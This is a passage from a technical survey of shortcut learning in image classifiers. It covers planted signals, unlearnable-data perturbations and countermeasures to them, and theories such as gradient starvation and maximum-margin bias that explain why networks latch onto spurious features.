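They also built the second dataset and compared several training methods on both. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, a method that tries to infer how the data divides into parts from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model, scored 67.2% when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, scoring 14.5% and 80.1%. EIIL and ordinary training each succeeded on the dataset that suited its built-in bias. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation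 to the label is the same in every part of the data, scored 66.4% and 84.7%, but it was given the division of the data into two halves.

Knowing the division makes the problem solvable because the rates can be measured separately in each half. Under the first process, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both halves, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other. Under the second, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both halves, and the rate for shape changes. The division helps only if the unstable feature's rate differs between the parts. Lin and colleagues suggest using information that often comes with images, such as the date or place of collection. Someone who knows that the labels should describe the digit's shape can also solve the problem without dividing the data.

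Nobody knows $p(x,y)$ for real photographs, so the ceiling itself has to be estimated, a problem with a long history according to *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026). Even a perfect estimate would be a single number for the recorded labels. An estimate of 97.0% would fit the patch example at $\rho = 0.95$ and a dataset with no patches and clearer silhouettes equally well.

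## Planting a known signal to measure its effect

Researchers can measure the effect of a shortcut signal by planting one themselves. They then know what the signal is, how often it matches the label, and what the same images look like without it.

### The procedure

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a signal, an alignment rate and a strength.
2. Add the signal to the training images according to their labels.
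3. Train a classifier on the altered images in the ordinary way.
4. Test it on two versions of the same held-out images, one with the signal and one without.
5. Train a second classifier of the same design on the unaltered images, and test it on both versions too.

The kind of signal determines what a classifier has to detect. A white patch changes one small area, while a brightness change can extend over the whole picture. The alignment rate determines the best achievable accuracy on the altered images and how many of them, if any, a classifier gets wrong by following the signal. The experimenter can also leave some images without a signal, so the classifier has to label those from their content.

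A planted signal's strength is how much it changes the image. If the signal always matches the label, a faint version allows the same 100% accuracy as a strong one, as long as a classifier can detect it. Strength therefore mainly affects how easily a network finds the signal.

In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) tested three signals of adjustable strength. The first sets a few colour values to maximum brightness, using the same ones for every image in a class. The second blends in a handwritten digit that gives the class number. The third brightens or darkens overlapping squares in a pattern specific to the class. One dataset was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, each 32 pixels wide and high. A network trained on unaltered images reached more than 70% accuracy on ordinary test images, but changing about 22 of the 3,072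 colour values in each training image was enough to keep test accuracy at or below 40%.

The signal's strength mattered more when the researchers randomly distorted the training images, a common technique called data augmentation. Strong augmentation cancelled the effect of 10% brightness changes, so they recommend 30% changes, which are easier to see.

### What the gap measures

The gap is the classifier's accuracy on test images with the signal minus its accuracy on those without. It can differ between classifiers that make the same predictions on every training image. In the patch example, suppose the patch matches the label in 95% of training images and two classifiers both follow the best rule. One checks both corners and treats a missing patch as no evidence. The other checks only class A's corner and treats an empty corner as evidence for class B. They agree on all the training images,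 since every one has a patch in one corner or the other, but they can disagree on test images without a patch.

| Test images | Checks both corners | Checks one corner | Uses content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch matches the label in 95% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| No patch | 90.0% | 77.3% | 90.0% |
| Patch always in the wrong corner | 55.3% | 55.3% | 90.0% |

The gap is 7.0 points for the first classifier and 19.7 for the second, although they rely on the patch equally during training. The 19.7 points combine a 7.0-point gain from the patch on patched images and a 12.7-point loss on clean ones, both measured against the content-only classifier, which training on clean data would ideally produce.

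If the two test sets differ only in the signal, a large accuracy gap between them proves that the classifier's predictions depend on the signal. The classifier may still have learned something about the content, since the second classifier scores 77.3% on clean images, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier can also depend on the signal when the gap is small. The first classifier loses no accuracy on clean images but misclassifies almost half of those with a misplaced patch. A third test set with conflicting signals would reveal this dependence.

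If the classifier trained on clean data loses accuracy when the patch is added, the patch is probably hiding something useful in the images. Even a well-controlled experiment measures only one signal's effect on one kind of network, and a scanner mark or copyright tag may have a different effect.

### White patches and three kinds of network

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, followed most of this procedure with white 4×4-pixel patches. Each class had its own patch position, so the alignment rate was 1. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), a longer version, lists the four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10.

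The experiment compared three architectures. A multi-layer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and compares them with one another. All three were nearly perfect on test images with patches and much worse on those without. Accuracy dropped most for vision transformers and least for convolutional networks.

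The 2026 paper's abstract and results are inconsistent about positional encodings, which are numbers that give a vision transformer the position of each image square. In the abstract, transformers without these encodings depend on the patches most, but in the results and conclusion, transformers with them do. The results also put transformers without them close to convolutional networks. The results are more reliable than the abstract and make more sense, because all the patches look alike and a network therefore needs a patch's position to get the class from it.

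The gap also grew with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network's parameters. Suhail and colleagues suggest that a low rate gives the network time to learn other features before it comes to rely on the patch. Suhail and Sethi found that accuracy on images without patches kept falling with longer training.

The ranking of architectures is less certain than the gap itself. Both papers measure the gap between two test sets without comparing against a network trained on clean data, so an architecture that learns little from small datasets even without patches would also have a large gap.

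### Unlearnable data

The extreme case is a signal that is almost invisible, appears on every training image and always matches the label. Researchers developed such signals to help people who publish photographs but don't want others to train models on them. A network trained on the altered images fits them almost perfectly but fails on unaltered ones. Researchers usually limit the change in each colour value to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, which people generally don't notice.

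Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise. They look for a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image $x_i$ that makes its label $y_i$ as easy as possible to predict:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is a network with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ is the training loss, and colour values run from 0 to 1. In practice they train the network for a few steps, then adjust every perturbation in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat until the network makes almost no errors. Someone who later trains on these images starts with a loss that is very easy to reduce.

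The noise can be different for every image or the same for a whole class. On CIFAR-10, a standard network called ResNet-18 scored about 95% on clean test images after training on clean data. It scored 19.93% after training on images with per-image noise and 16.42% after training on images with class noise, compared with 10% for guessing.

Huang and colleagues also tried random noise. The network learned normally when they drew the noise separately for each image, but it eventually failed on clean images when they drew the noise once per class, so that it depended on the label. Stopping training early, at around the fifteenth pass through the data, avoided most of the damage from per-class random noise but not from error-minimising noise.

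Yu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022, first released in 2021) that individual error-minimising noise has an explicit correlation with the label, contrary to earlier belief. They took the perturbations from several methods, without the photographs, and fitted a linear model, which can only add up weighted pixel values, to predict each image's label. The model fitted 91.5% to 100% of the perturbations correctly, compared with 49.9% of clean images.

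To test whether such a simple pattern was enough, Yu and colleagues made perturbations without using any network or photograph. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew a random point around it for each image in the class. They turned each coordinate of the point into a uniform block of 8×8 pixels, then scaled the resulting pattern down and added it to the image. Generating the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

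Training on these images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.7% to 13.5%. The signal needed the blocks to work. When every pixel had its own random value, ordinary cropping and flipping during training made the signal ineffective, and accuracy stayed high.

Later work showed that a pattern readable by a linear model is sufficient but not necessary to create a shortcut. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) examined autoregressive perturbations, in which a fixed rule determines each pixel's value from its neighbours. A linear model fitted only 39.58% of these, compared with 53.88% of clean images. Networks still detect the pattern easily, and in a later test a ResNet-18 trained on it reached only 17.57% accuracy on clean images.

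### One pixel

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, reduced the signal to a single pixel. For each class, they set the pixel at one position to the same extreme colour, such as pure red or white, in every image. They searched 8,192 combinations of position and colour (32×32 positions and eight colours) for the one that changed the images of the class most, relative to how much the change varied between images. The search took about 30 seconds.

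ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 15.56% on clean CIFAR-10 test images, down from 94.01%. Using a larger network did not help. Six versions of another network, with 0.37 million to 145.84 million parameters, all scored between 14.74% and 21.75%.

To test how the networks handled conflicting signals, Wu and colleagues then put the perturbations on other images chosen at random. The network trained on one-pixel data predicted the perturbation's class 72.43% of the time. A network trained on clean data did so 9.82% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

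The resistance that convolutional networks showed in the white-patch study doesn't extend to every local signal. After training on one-pixel data, two compact vision transformers scored 17.95% and 18.21%, slightly more than ResNet-18 and well above DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, which scored 11.45%. The transformers had scored lower than the convolutional networks after clean training, at 88.98% and 87.46%.

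### Mixing altered and clean images

Someone who collects images from the internet will get many without a planted signal. Yu and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the whole set. It reached 86.3% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 86.5% for a network trained on only the clean 20%. The perturbed images contributed almost nothing, but they didn't damage what the network learned from the rest.

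The result is very different if the clean images come from other classes. When the researchers perturbed every training image of three classes and none of the other seven, accuracy on clean test images was 0.6% for the three and 94.0% for the seven. Every training image of the three classes had the signal, so the network, like the classifier that checks only one corner, treated a missing signal as evidence for one of the other seven.

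Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, offer an explanation for why altered images do so little harm when mixed with clean ones. Each training step follows the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss changes fastest. If the gradients from clean and altered images are at right angles, a small step that lowers the loss on one group leaves the loss on the other unchanged. With a fraction $\alpha$ of the data altered, the loss on clean images then falls as if the network were training on them alone, with the learning rate multiplied by $1-\alpha$.

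They checked the angle by comparing average gradients from clean and altered images while a network trained on altered data. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles. For their own perturbations, it fell from 0.634 at the start to $-0.082$ after ten passes through the data. For autoregressive perturbations, it stayed above 0.97 for the first four passes. The assumption of right angles therefore fails early in training for some methods, so the explanation is only approximate.

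It also may not apply to every kind of unlearnable data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* makes labels harder to predict instead of planting an easy signal. In its experiments, training on a clean half of the dataset gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the altered images lowered this to 69.68%.

### Countermeasures

Whether a network can still learn from altered images depends on how well the countermeasure suits the signal. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of training ResNet-18. Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image. RandAugment applies random distortions, such as rotations and colour changes. At every step, adversarial training adds the small perturbation that most increases the network's loss. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

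| Training method | Clean data | Error-minimising noise | One pixel | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% | 16.67% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 25.83% | 61.68% | 24.38% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 36.26% | 79.70% | 33.85% |
| Adversarial training | 82.72% | 83.02% | 11.08% | 10.61% |
| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.50% | 85.06% | 44.86% | 46.23% |

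Adversarial training removes the effect of error-minimising noise because it adds perturbations of the same size to every part of the image. It can't disguise a pixel that has changed by far more than 8 steps. Cutout sometimes covers that pixel but leaves most of a pattern that fills the image. Neither countermeasure works on its own when the two signals are combined, and even the best combination of countermeasures in the table recovers less than half the accuracy of clean training.

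Simple image processing can also be effective. Error-minimising noise evidently depends on colour, because converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy from 24.82% to 89.15% in tests by Liu and colleagues. This was slightly above the 88.84% for clean greyscale images.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose another countermeasure for perturbations that are the same across a class. They fit a linear model to the altered images and then remove the directions it uses, which mostly correspond to the planted patterns, from every image. This requires no clean copies, and in their experiments it often worked better than adversarial training with much less computation.

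### Perturbations from a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues use the linear patterns directly. They first train a linear classifier on the clean images, then adjust each perturbation until it meets two requirements. The classifier must predict the image's label from the perturbation alone, and it must assign about equal probability to every class once they subtract the perturbation from the image. They release the images with the perturbations subtracted.

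Generating these perturbations for CIFAR-10 takes about 40 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise on their equipment. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%. When they moved the perturbations to other test images, the network predicted the perturbation's class 96.36% of the time. Converting images to greyscale had cancelled the effect of error-minimising noise, but with these perturbations accuracy was still only 17.01%.

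Other countermeasures still work. Saving the images with very strong JPEG compression raised accuracy to 76.71%, compared with 83.90% for clean images compressed the same way. Adversarial training at the usual limit of 8 steps reached 79.25%, compared with 80.59% on clean data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered images keep their visual features, so there will always be ways to learn from them. They regard the computation that adversarial training requires as a practical protection.

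### Why the content can remain and go unused

Most of these "unlearnable" datasets still contain the information needed to classify the images. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a network trained on clean data correctly classified 99.96% of the original training images, 99.52% of them after the one-pixel change, and 94.00% with error-minimising noise. Adversarial training on the altered images recovers most of the accuracy, which also suggests that the information is still there.

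Training may not use the content even when it is available. When a signal always matches the label, the content can't predict the label any better, and once the network has learned the signal, the loss does little to make it learn the content. The loss for one image is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the recorded label. The network calculates $p_y$ from a score for each class, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the recorded label's score is $p_y - 1$. Once the signal has raised $p_y$ to 0.99, this derivative is only $-0.01$. Further updates to the network shrink accordingly, including any that would help it recognise the content.

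This explains why training does little to make the network use the content as well once it follows the signal. Why the network follows the signal first is a separate question, and the answer depends on how easily it can extract each feature.

Networks sometimes learn part of the content anyway. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on unlearnable data and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned nothing useful, accuracy should be close to the 35.97% achieved with random earlier layers. The highest accuracy was 69.99%, for perturbations that resemble features of other classes. Autoregressive perturbations gave 58.73%. Error-minimising noise gave 39.56%, or 34.09% when every image in a class had the same noise, so those networks had learned almost nothing reusable.

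A network that already recognises objects before it sees the altered data is in a different position. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, started with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained all its layers further on altered CIFAR-10 images:

| CIFAR-10 training images | From scratch | After ImageNet training |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Synthetic block patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% |
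| BAIT perturbations | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The same pretrained network reached 84.10% with clean CIFAR-10 images, so the older signals still lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points. Li and colleagues designed BAIT to overcome pretraining. It adjusts each class's perturbation until adding it to images of other classes makes a network assign them to that class. This overrides the content that the network already recognises. The strongest JPEG compression partly undid the effect, raising accuracy to 68.08%, but it also made the images visibly worse.

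Pretraining doesn't protect against every signal. Wu and colleagues report that a network trained first on clean CIFAR-10 images and then on the one-pixel version still performed badly on clean test images.

Giving the network additional tasks can also preserve learning. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained networks to simultaneously classify scenes, estimate depth, find key points and divide images into regions. A signal tied to the scene class doesn't determine depth, so the network still has to use the image content for the other tasks. Existing perturbations had little effect on any of the four tasks, including scene classification. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to conflicts between the tasks' losses, which make it hard for one perturbation to lower them all.

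They also propose a measure of unlearnability that doesn't use test accuracy. It counts the parts of a network where small parameter changes still substantially affect the training loss, and divides the count for altered data by the count for clean data. A lower ratio is supposed to mean that the network learned less. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ratio was 0.187 for error-minimising noise and 0.157 for the one-pixel signal. But adversarial training lowered the ratio for error-minimising noise to 0.120, even though it restores accuracy on that kind of data to above 80%. The ratio is therefore a poor substitute for training a network and testing it on clean images.

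## Predicting whether training will favour the signal

Once a network classifies its training images correctly from a planted signal, it learns little about their content from further training. Whether it comes to rely on the signal this way depends on how well each feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature's predictivity is the fraction of images in which it points to the recorded label. For a shortcut signal, this is the alignment rate. A feature's availability is how easily a network extracts it from the image. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues built synthetic data in which they could vary predictivity and availability independently.

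Each example began as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched it at most 90% of the time. The researchers multiplied each number by a scaling factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and added the two. A larger scaling factor makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity.

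The optimal classifier also uses a shortcut that adds evidence, so a network that relies on one isn't necessarily biased. Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and measured how much more closely its decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature. They subtracted the same measurement for the optimal classifier, so the result is zero if the network relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does.

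When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut's scaling factor was 64 times that of the core feature, the networks gave the shortcut too much weight, even though it was right only 85% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks had little of it, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

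The same effect appeared in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive than the smaller shape's. On images from Waterbirds, raising the background's alignment rate lowered accuracy on conflicting images far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Removing the background's colour or reducing its area raised that accuracy again.

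### Simplicity bias

Training tends to find simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this on data with several features that each predict the label. A single cut-off on the simplest feature separates the classes, while the other features alternate between the classes in five bands. When the researchers randomised the simple feature, the trained networks did no better than chance. When they randomised all the complex features instead, the networks still ranked the examples perfectly. These results held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

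Simplicity has no agreed measure. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters needed to learn a feature, and how well a linear model can read the feature from an untrained network. Another measure counts coarse, low-frequency patterns as simple. In line with this, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that once a network starts learning from a few low frequencies, those frequencies dominate training at the expense of high ones.

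Paren's own experiments use parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden half of the input bits is odd or even. More bits make the feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive. Transformers were more robust to errors, and multi-layer perceptrons were better at learning long parities when they had more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

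*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) found that a model of fixed size relied more on the shortcut as the core task became more complex.

### Gradient starvation

A small example shows how an easy feature holds back a harder one. Suppose a linear classifier receives two numbers per image, the content and the patch. The content is $+1$ or $-1$ and always gives the right label. The patch is $+10$ or $-10$ and gives the right label in 90% of images. The classifier's score is the weighted sum of the two numbers, and both weights start at zero.

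1. At the start, every image has the same influence on the weights: the derivative of its loss with respect to the score has size 0.5. The first step changes the patch's weight eight times as much as the content's, because $10 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 8$. The score multiplies the patch's weight by 10 again, so the patch's contribution grows 80 times as fast.
2. The aligned images soon have a low loss. If the content's weight is still near zero, the patch's contribution levels off at $\log 9 = 2.2$. The derivative is then 0.1 for an aligned image and 0.9 for a conflicting one, and the two groups' effects on the patch's weight cancel.
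3. Both groups still push the content's weight up, but their average influence is now $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, compared with 0.5 at the start.

The influence that remains at an alignment rate $\rho$ is $2\rho(1-\rho)$, which is 0.095 at 95%, 0.02 at 99% and zero at 100%. The conflicting images contribute half of it, however few there are.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features of different strengths and proved that strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features whose learning is linked, and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

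The paper also gives an example with points in a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight line could just barely separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curve.

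In the linear example, the classifier would eventually learn the content from the conflicting images, but a large network can memorise those images instead. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes how a model learns the shortcut, then fits the conflicting images using details unique to each one, which leaves no error from which to learn the content. According to *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), a small set of neurons does most of this memorising. Memorisation would explain how a network can correctly classify all 56 waterbirds on land in training but do badly on new ones.

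### The maximum-margin argument

Even when the content predicts the label perfectly, training can settle on a solution that depends mostly on the signal. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace this to training's tendency towards the maximum-margin solution. An image's margin is its score in favour of the recorded label. If a linear classifier can get every training image right, ordinary training moves towards the solution that gives every image a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights.

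In the same example, each image has two numbers, a patch of $\pm 10$ and content of $\pm 1$. If the two never conflict, a classifier that uses the content alone needs a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1. The maximum-margin solution reaches the same margin with a weight of 0.099 on the patch and 0.0099 on the content, so the patch supplies 99% of the score. This reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to about 0.01.

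With conflicting images and no other features, the solution would use only the content. Real images also have details of their own. Suppose there are 10 conflicting images, each with a unique detail of size $\sqrt{300} \approx 17.3$. Let $a$ be the patch's contribution to the score of an aligned image, so the content contributes $1-a$. In a conflicting image the patch contributes $-a$, so the detail must add $2a$ to bring the margin up to 1. The sum of squared weights is

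$$\frac{a^2}{100} + (1-a)^2 + 10 \times \frac{(2a)^2}{300},$$

which is smallest at $a = 0.875$. This solution has a sum of 0.125, compared with 1 for content alone. It gets every training image right, but a new conflicting image has no memorised detail, so its margin is $0.125 - 0.875 = -0.75$ and the classifier gets it wrong.

For a patch of size $B$, $k$ conflicting images and details of size $M$, the general solution is

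$$a = \frac{1}{1 + 1/B^2 + 4k/M^2}.$$

In this example, the content outweighs the patch once there are 75 conflicting images, or if the patch is small. At $B = 0.1$, the patch contributes only 1% of the score.

Puli and colleagues prove a version of this for random noise instead of unique details. Their theorem requires a large enough training set, fewer than 10% conflicting images, enough noise dimensions relative to the number of conflicting images, and a large enough shortcut. In their experiment, a linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each reached 100% training accuracy. Even after 50,000 passes, it stayed below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. The model had fewer parameters than training examples, so the problem can occur without an oversized model.

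### Theory from 2026

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case where the content is harder to extract. Each input is a list of $d$ values of $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining values are noise.

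They analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each small batch of examples. The shortcut's weights grow exponentially almost from the start. The content's weights can grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with $\sqrt{d}$. Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, the network nearly stops learning the content. Its accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, after about as much training as it would need to learn the content without a shortcut.

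The full proof requires small initial weights, large batches of new examples, and a conflicting fraction that shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. It therefore doesn't directly cover a dataset with a constant 5% of conflicting images.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) instead uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how much a small training step on one image changes the output for another. In a very wide network, the NTK stays nearly constant during training, and its eigenfunctions are output patterns that training fits independently. With squared-error loss, the remaining error in pattern $i$ after time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\kappa_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Training therefore fits a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue in a tenth of the time.

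For a linear network and data in round clusters, Lim and colleagues show that larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. Aligned images form the largest clusters, so the network learns the shortcut fastest. The shortcut also keeps more influence after training, provided the images within each cluster vary. For example, two clusters might hold 47.5% and 2.5% of the images, with centres at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions. If every cluster has a variance of 0.5, Lim and colleagues' formula gives the two directions weights of 0.49 and 0.05. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.96.

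They also use the kernel to measure availability in real networks. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the shortcut had higher availability than the true label in a pretrained ResNet-18. However, they identified the shortcut by looking at what the network had learned, which weakens this evidence. An experiment with handwritten digits is more useful for prediction. The availability of a corner patch rose as they enlarged it from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels.

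*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that a network learns the shortcut faster early in training. The proof uses another simplified model of the data and again assumes a very wide network.

### When networks learn the content later

A network that learns the shortcut first can still learn the content. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, when the conflicting fraction was large enough, some neurons later learned the content while others kept the shortcut. Their idealised calculation for one neuron implies that cutting the conflicting fraction from 5% to 1% makes the content take roughly three times as long to catch up. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already found experimentally that networks form separate subnetworks for the two features and keep the shortcut even after fully learning the content.

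The size of the dataset may determine which feature a classifier learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description's length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a shortcut rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per image to correct, while a content rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per image to correct. The shortcut rule gives the shorter total only for datasets of fewer than 4,500 images, so on this view training on a larger dataset should favour the content rule.

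More data can also favour a complicated signal. If memorising a large set of watermarks takes 10,000 bits but removes all remaining errors, that rule becomes the shortest above 90,000 images. Marty and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits with colours and watermarks, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The theory does not account for training time. Paren found that with a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could slow a transformer's learning enough to lower its final accuracy.

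Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that weight decay makes networks abandon shortcuts. They assume that a solution based on the shortcut has larger weights than one based on content, so that weight decay gradually moves the network from the first to the second. The predicted delay is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda_w}\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{content}}},$$

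where $\lambda_w$ is the strength of weight decay and each $V$ is a sum of squared weights.

Their image experiments provide limited support for this. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images so that the border matched the class in 95% of training images. Accuracy on images without borders was 58–69% with weak weight decay, 55–58% with intermediate and 26–44% with strong, even though weak decay should have preserved the shortcut. The predicted relation between weight decay and delay also did not hold. On Waterbirds, the weights shrank as expected, but the network did not switch to the content.

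The same study gives clear evidence about the alignment rate. With weight decay held constant, accuracy on images without borders fell as the border became more reliable:

| Border matches the class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

### Where shortcut learning sits in the network

If one layer were responsible for a shortcut, retraining that layer might be enough to remove it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by dividing networks into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on images with a shortcut and the others on the same images without it, then measured errors on clean test images.

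The researchers distinguished two ways in which early blocks can cause errors. The blocks can encode the shortcut, which leads later blocks trained on the altered data to use it. They can also lose the content, so that later blocks can't recover it even when trained on clean data. The researchers compared four architectures, including a vision transformer, on Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits as watermarks.

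No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Shallow layers contributed most to encoding the shortcut, and deep layers to losing the content. In fine-tuned networks, the dataset and architecture explained 87.0% of the variation in which layers encoded the shortcut, so results from one network are a poor guide to which layers to retrain in another.

### Rare signals

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of training images carrying their rare pattern from one to a few thousand. They then measured how often adding the pattern to a test image substantially raised the predicted probability of the pattern's class. For a strong random pattern covering the whole image, one to three altered images among at least 50,000 were enough to raise this measure significantly. Small patterns generally had a weaker effect.

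This seems to conflict with the theories in which training favours frequent features. The likely explanation is that these patterns were large and appeared in only one class, so the training set had no images in which they were misleading. A pattern can also affect the prediction without displacing the content.

Weight decay and random noise in the input reduced the effect, but gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, did not. The altered images were also easier to identify as part of the training set, which is a privacy risk. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) later gave a theoretical analysis of how networks memorise features unrelated to the task.

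### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ on whether linear models favour available features. Hermann and colleagues prove that very wide linear networks do not, but that networks with ReLU units do. Their proof assumes very little variation within each class. Lim and colleagues consider this assumption risky because, in their analysis, that variation gives the shortcut its lasting influence. The linear models that Puli and colleagues study favour the shortcut because they can use noise to fit the examples that conflict with it.

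The maximum-margin argument is also incomplete. Puli and colleagues show that their linear model uses only the content if every training image must have the same margin. Lim and colleagues reply that a strong penalty on large scores makes the decision boundary approach the one for squared-error loss, and that boundary can still favour the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues assume that the shortcut needs smaller weights than the content, which makes it attractive, whereas Truong and Truong assume that it needs larger ones, which leads networks to abandon it. Truong and Truong also contradict themselves by assuming smaller weights when they explain why training reaches the shortcut first. Either assumption can hold, because a patch that changes the input a lot needs only a small weight, while a faint one needs a large weight.

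Li and colleagues model training images as players in an evolutionary game. They conclude that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts and that small batches favour core features, but their model assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist. Their conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose proof requires large batches. Li and colleagues also found that input noise increased reliance on colour in handwritten digits, whereas it reduced reliance on the rare patterns that Yang and colleagues planted. Noise may obscure a digit's shape more than its colour.

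The effect of model size is equally unsettled. Hermann and colleagues found that greater depth increased the bias in their experiments, but *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* reports that larger models were more robust.

### Judging the risk before training

None of these theories can predict how much accuracy a real classifier will lose, but they suggest what to check:

- Alignment rate: a higher rate means more risk, and a rate of 100% is the most dangerous. The evidence is strong, because theory and experiments on several datasets agree.
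- Number of conflicting images: count them as well as calculating their share, because a large network can memorise a few dozen. The evidence is moderate and mostly theoretical, and there is no safe number that applies to every dataset.
- Visual simplicity: a uniform colour or fixed mark is riskier than a pattern that takes several steps to recognise, especially if the content is difficult. The evidence is strong for synthetic data but weaker for ranking signals in photographs, because researchers measure simplicity in different ways.
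- Size: a signal that covers more of the image is usually more available. Several controlled experiments support this, but the one-pixel shortcut shows that a small signal can also be enough.
- Pretraining: a network that already recognises the content may rely less on a new signal. The evidence is mixed. ImageNet training weakened some planted perturbations, but pretrained networks still relied on backgrounds in Waterbirds.
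- Regularisation: weight decay is not a dependable safeguard. It reduced the effect of rare patterns, but stronger weight decay did not improve clean accuracy in the border experiment.

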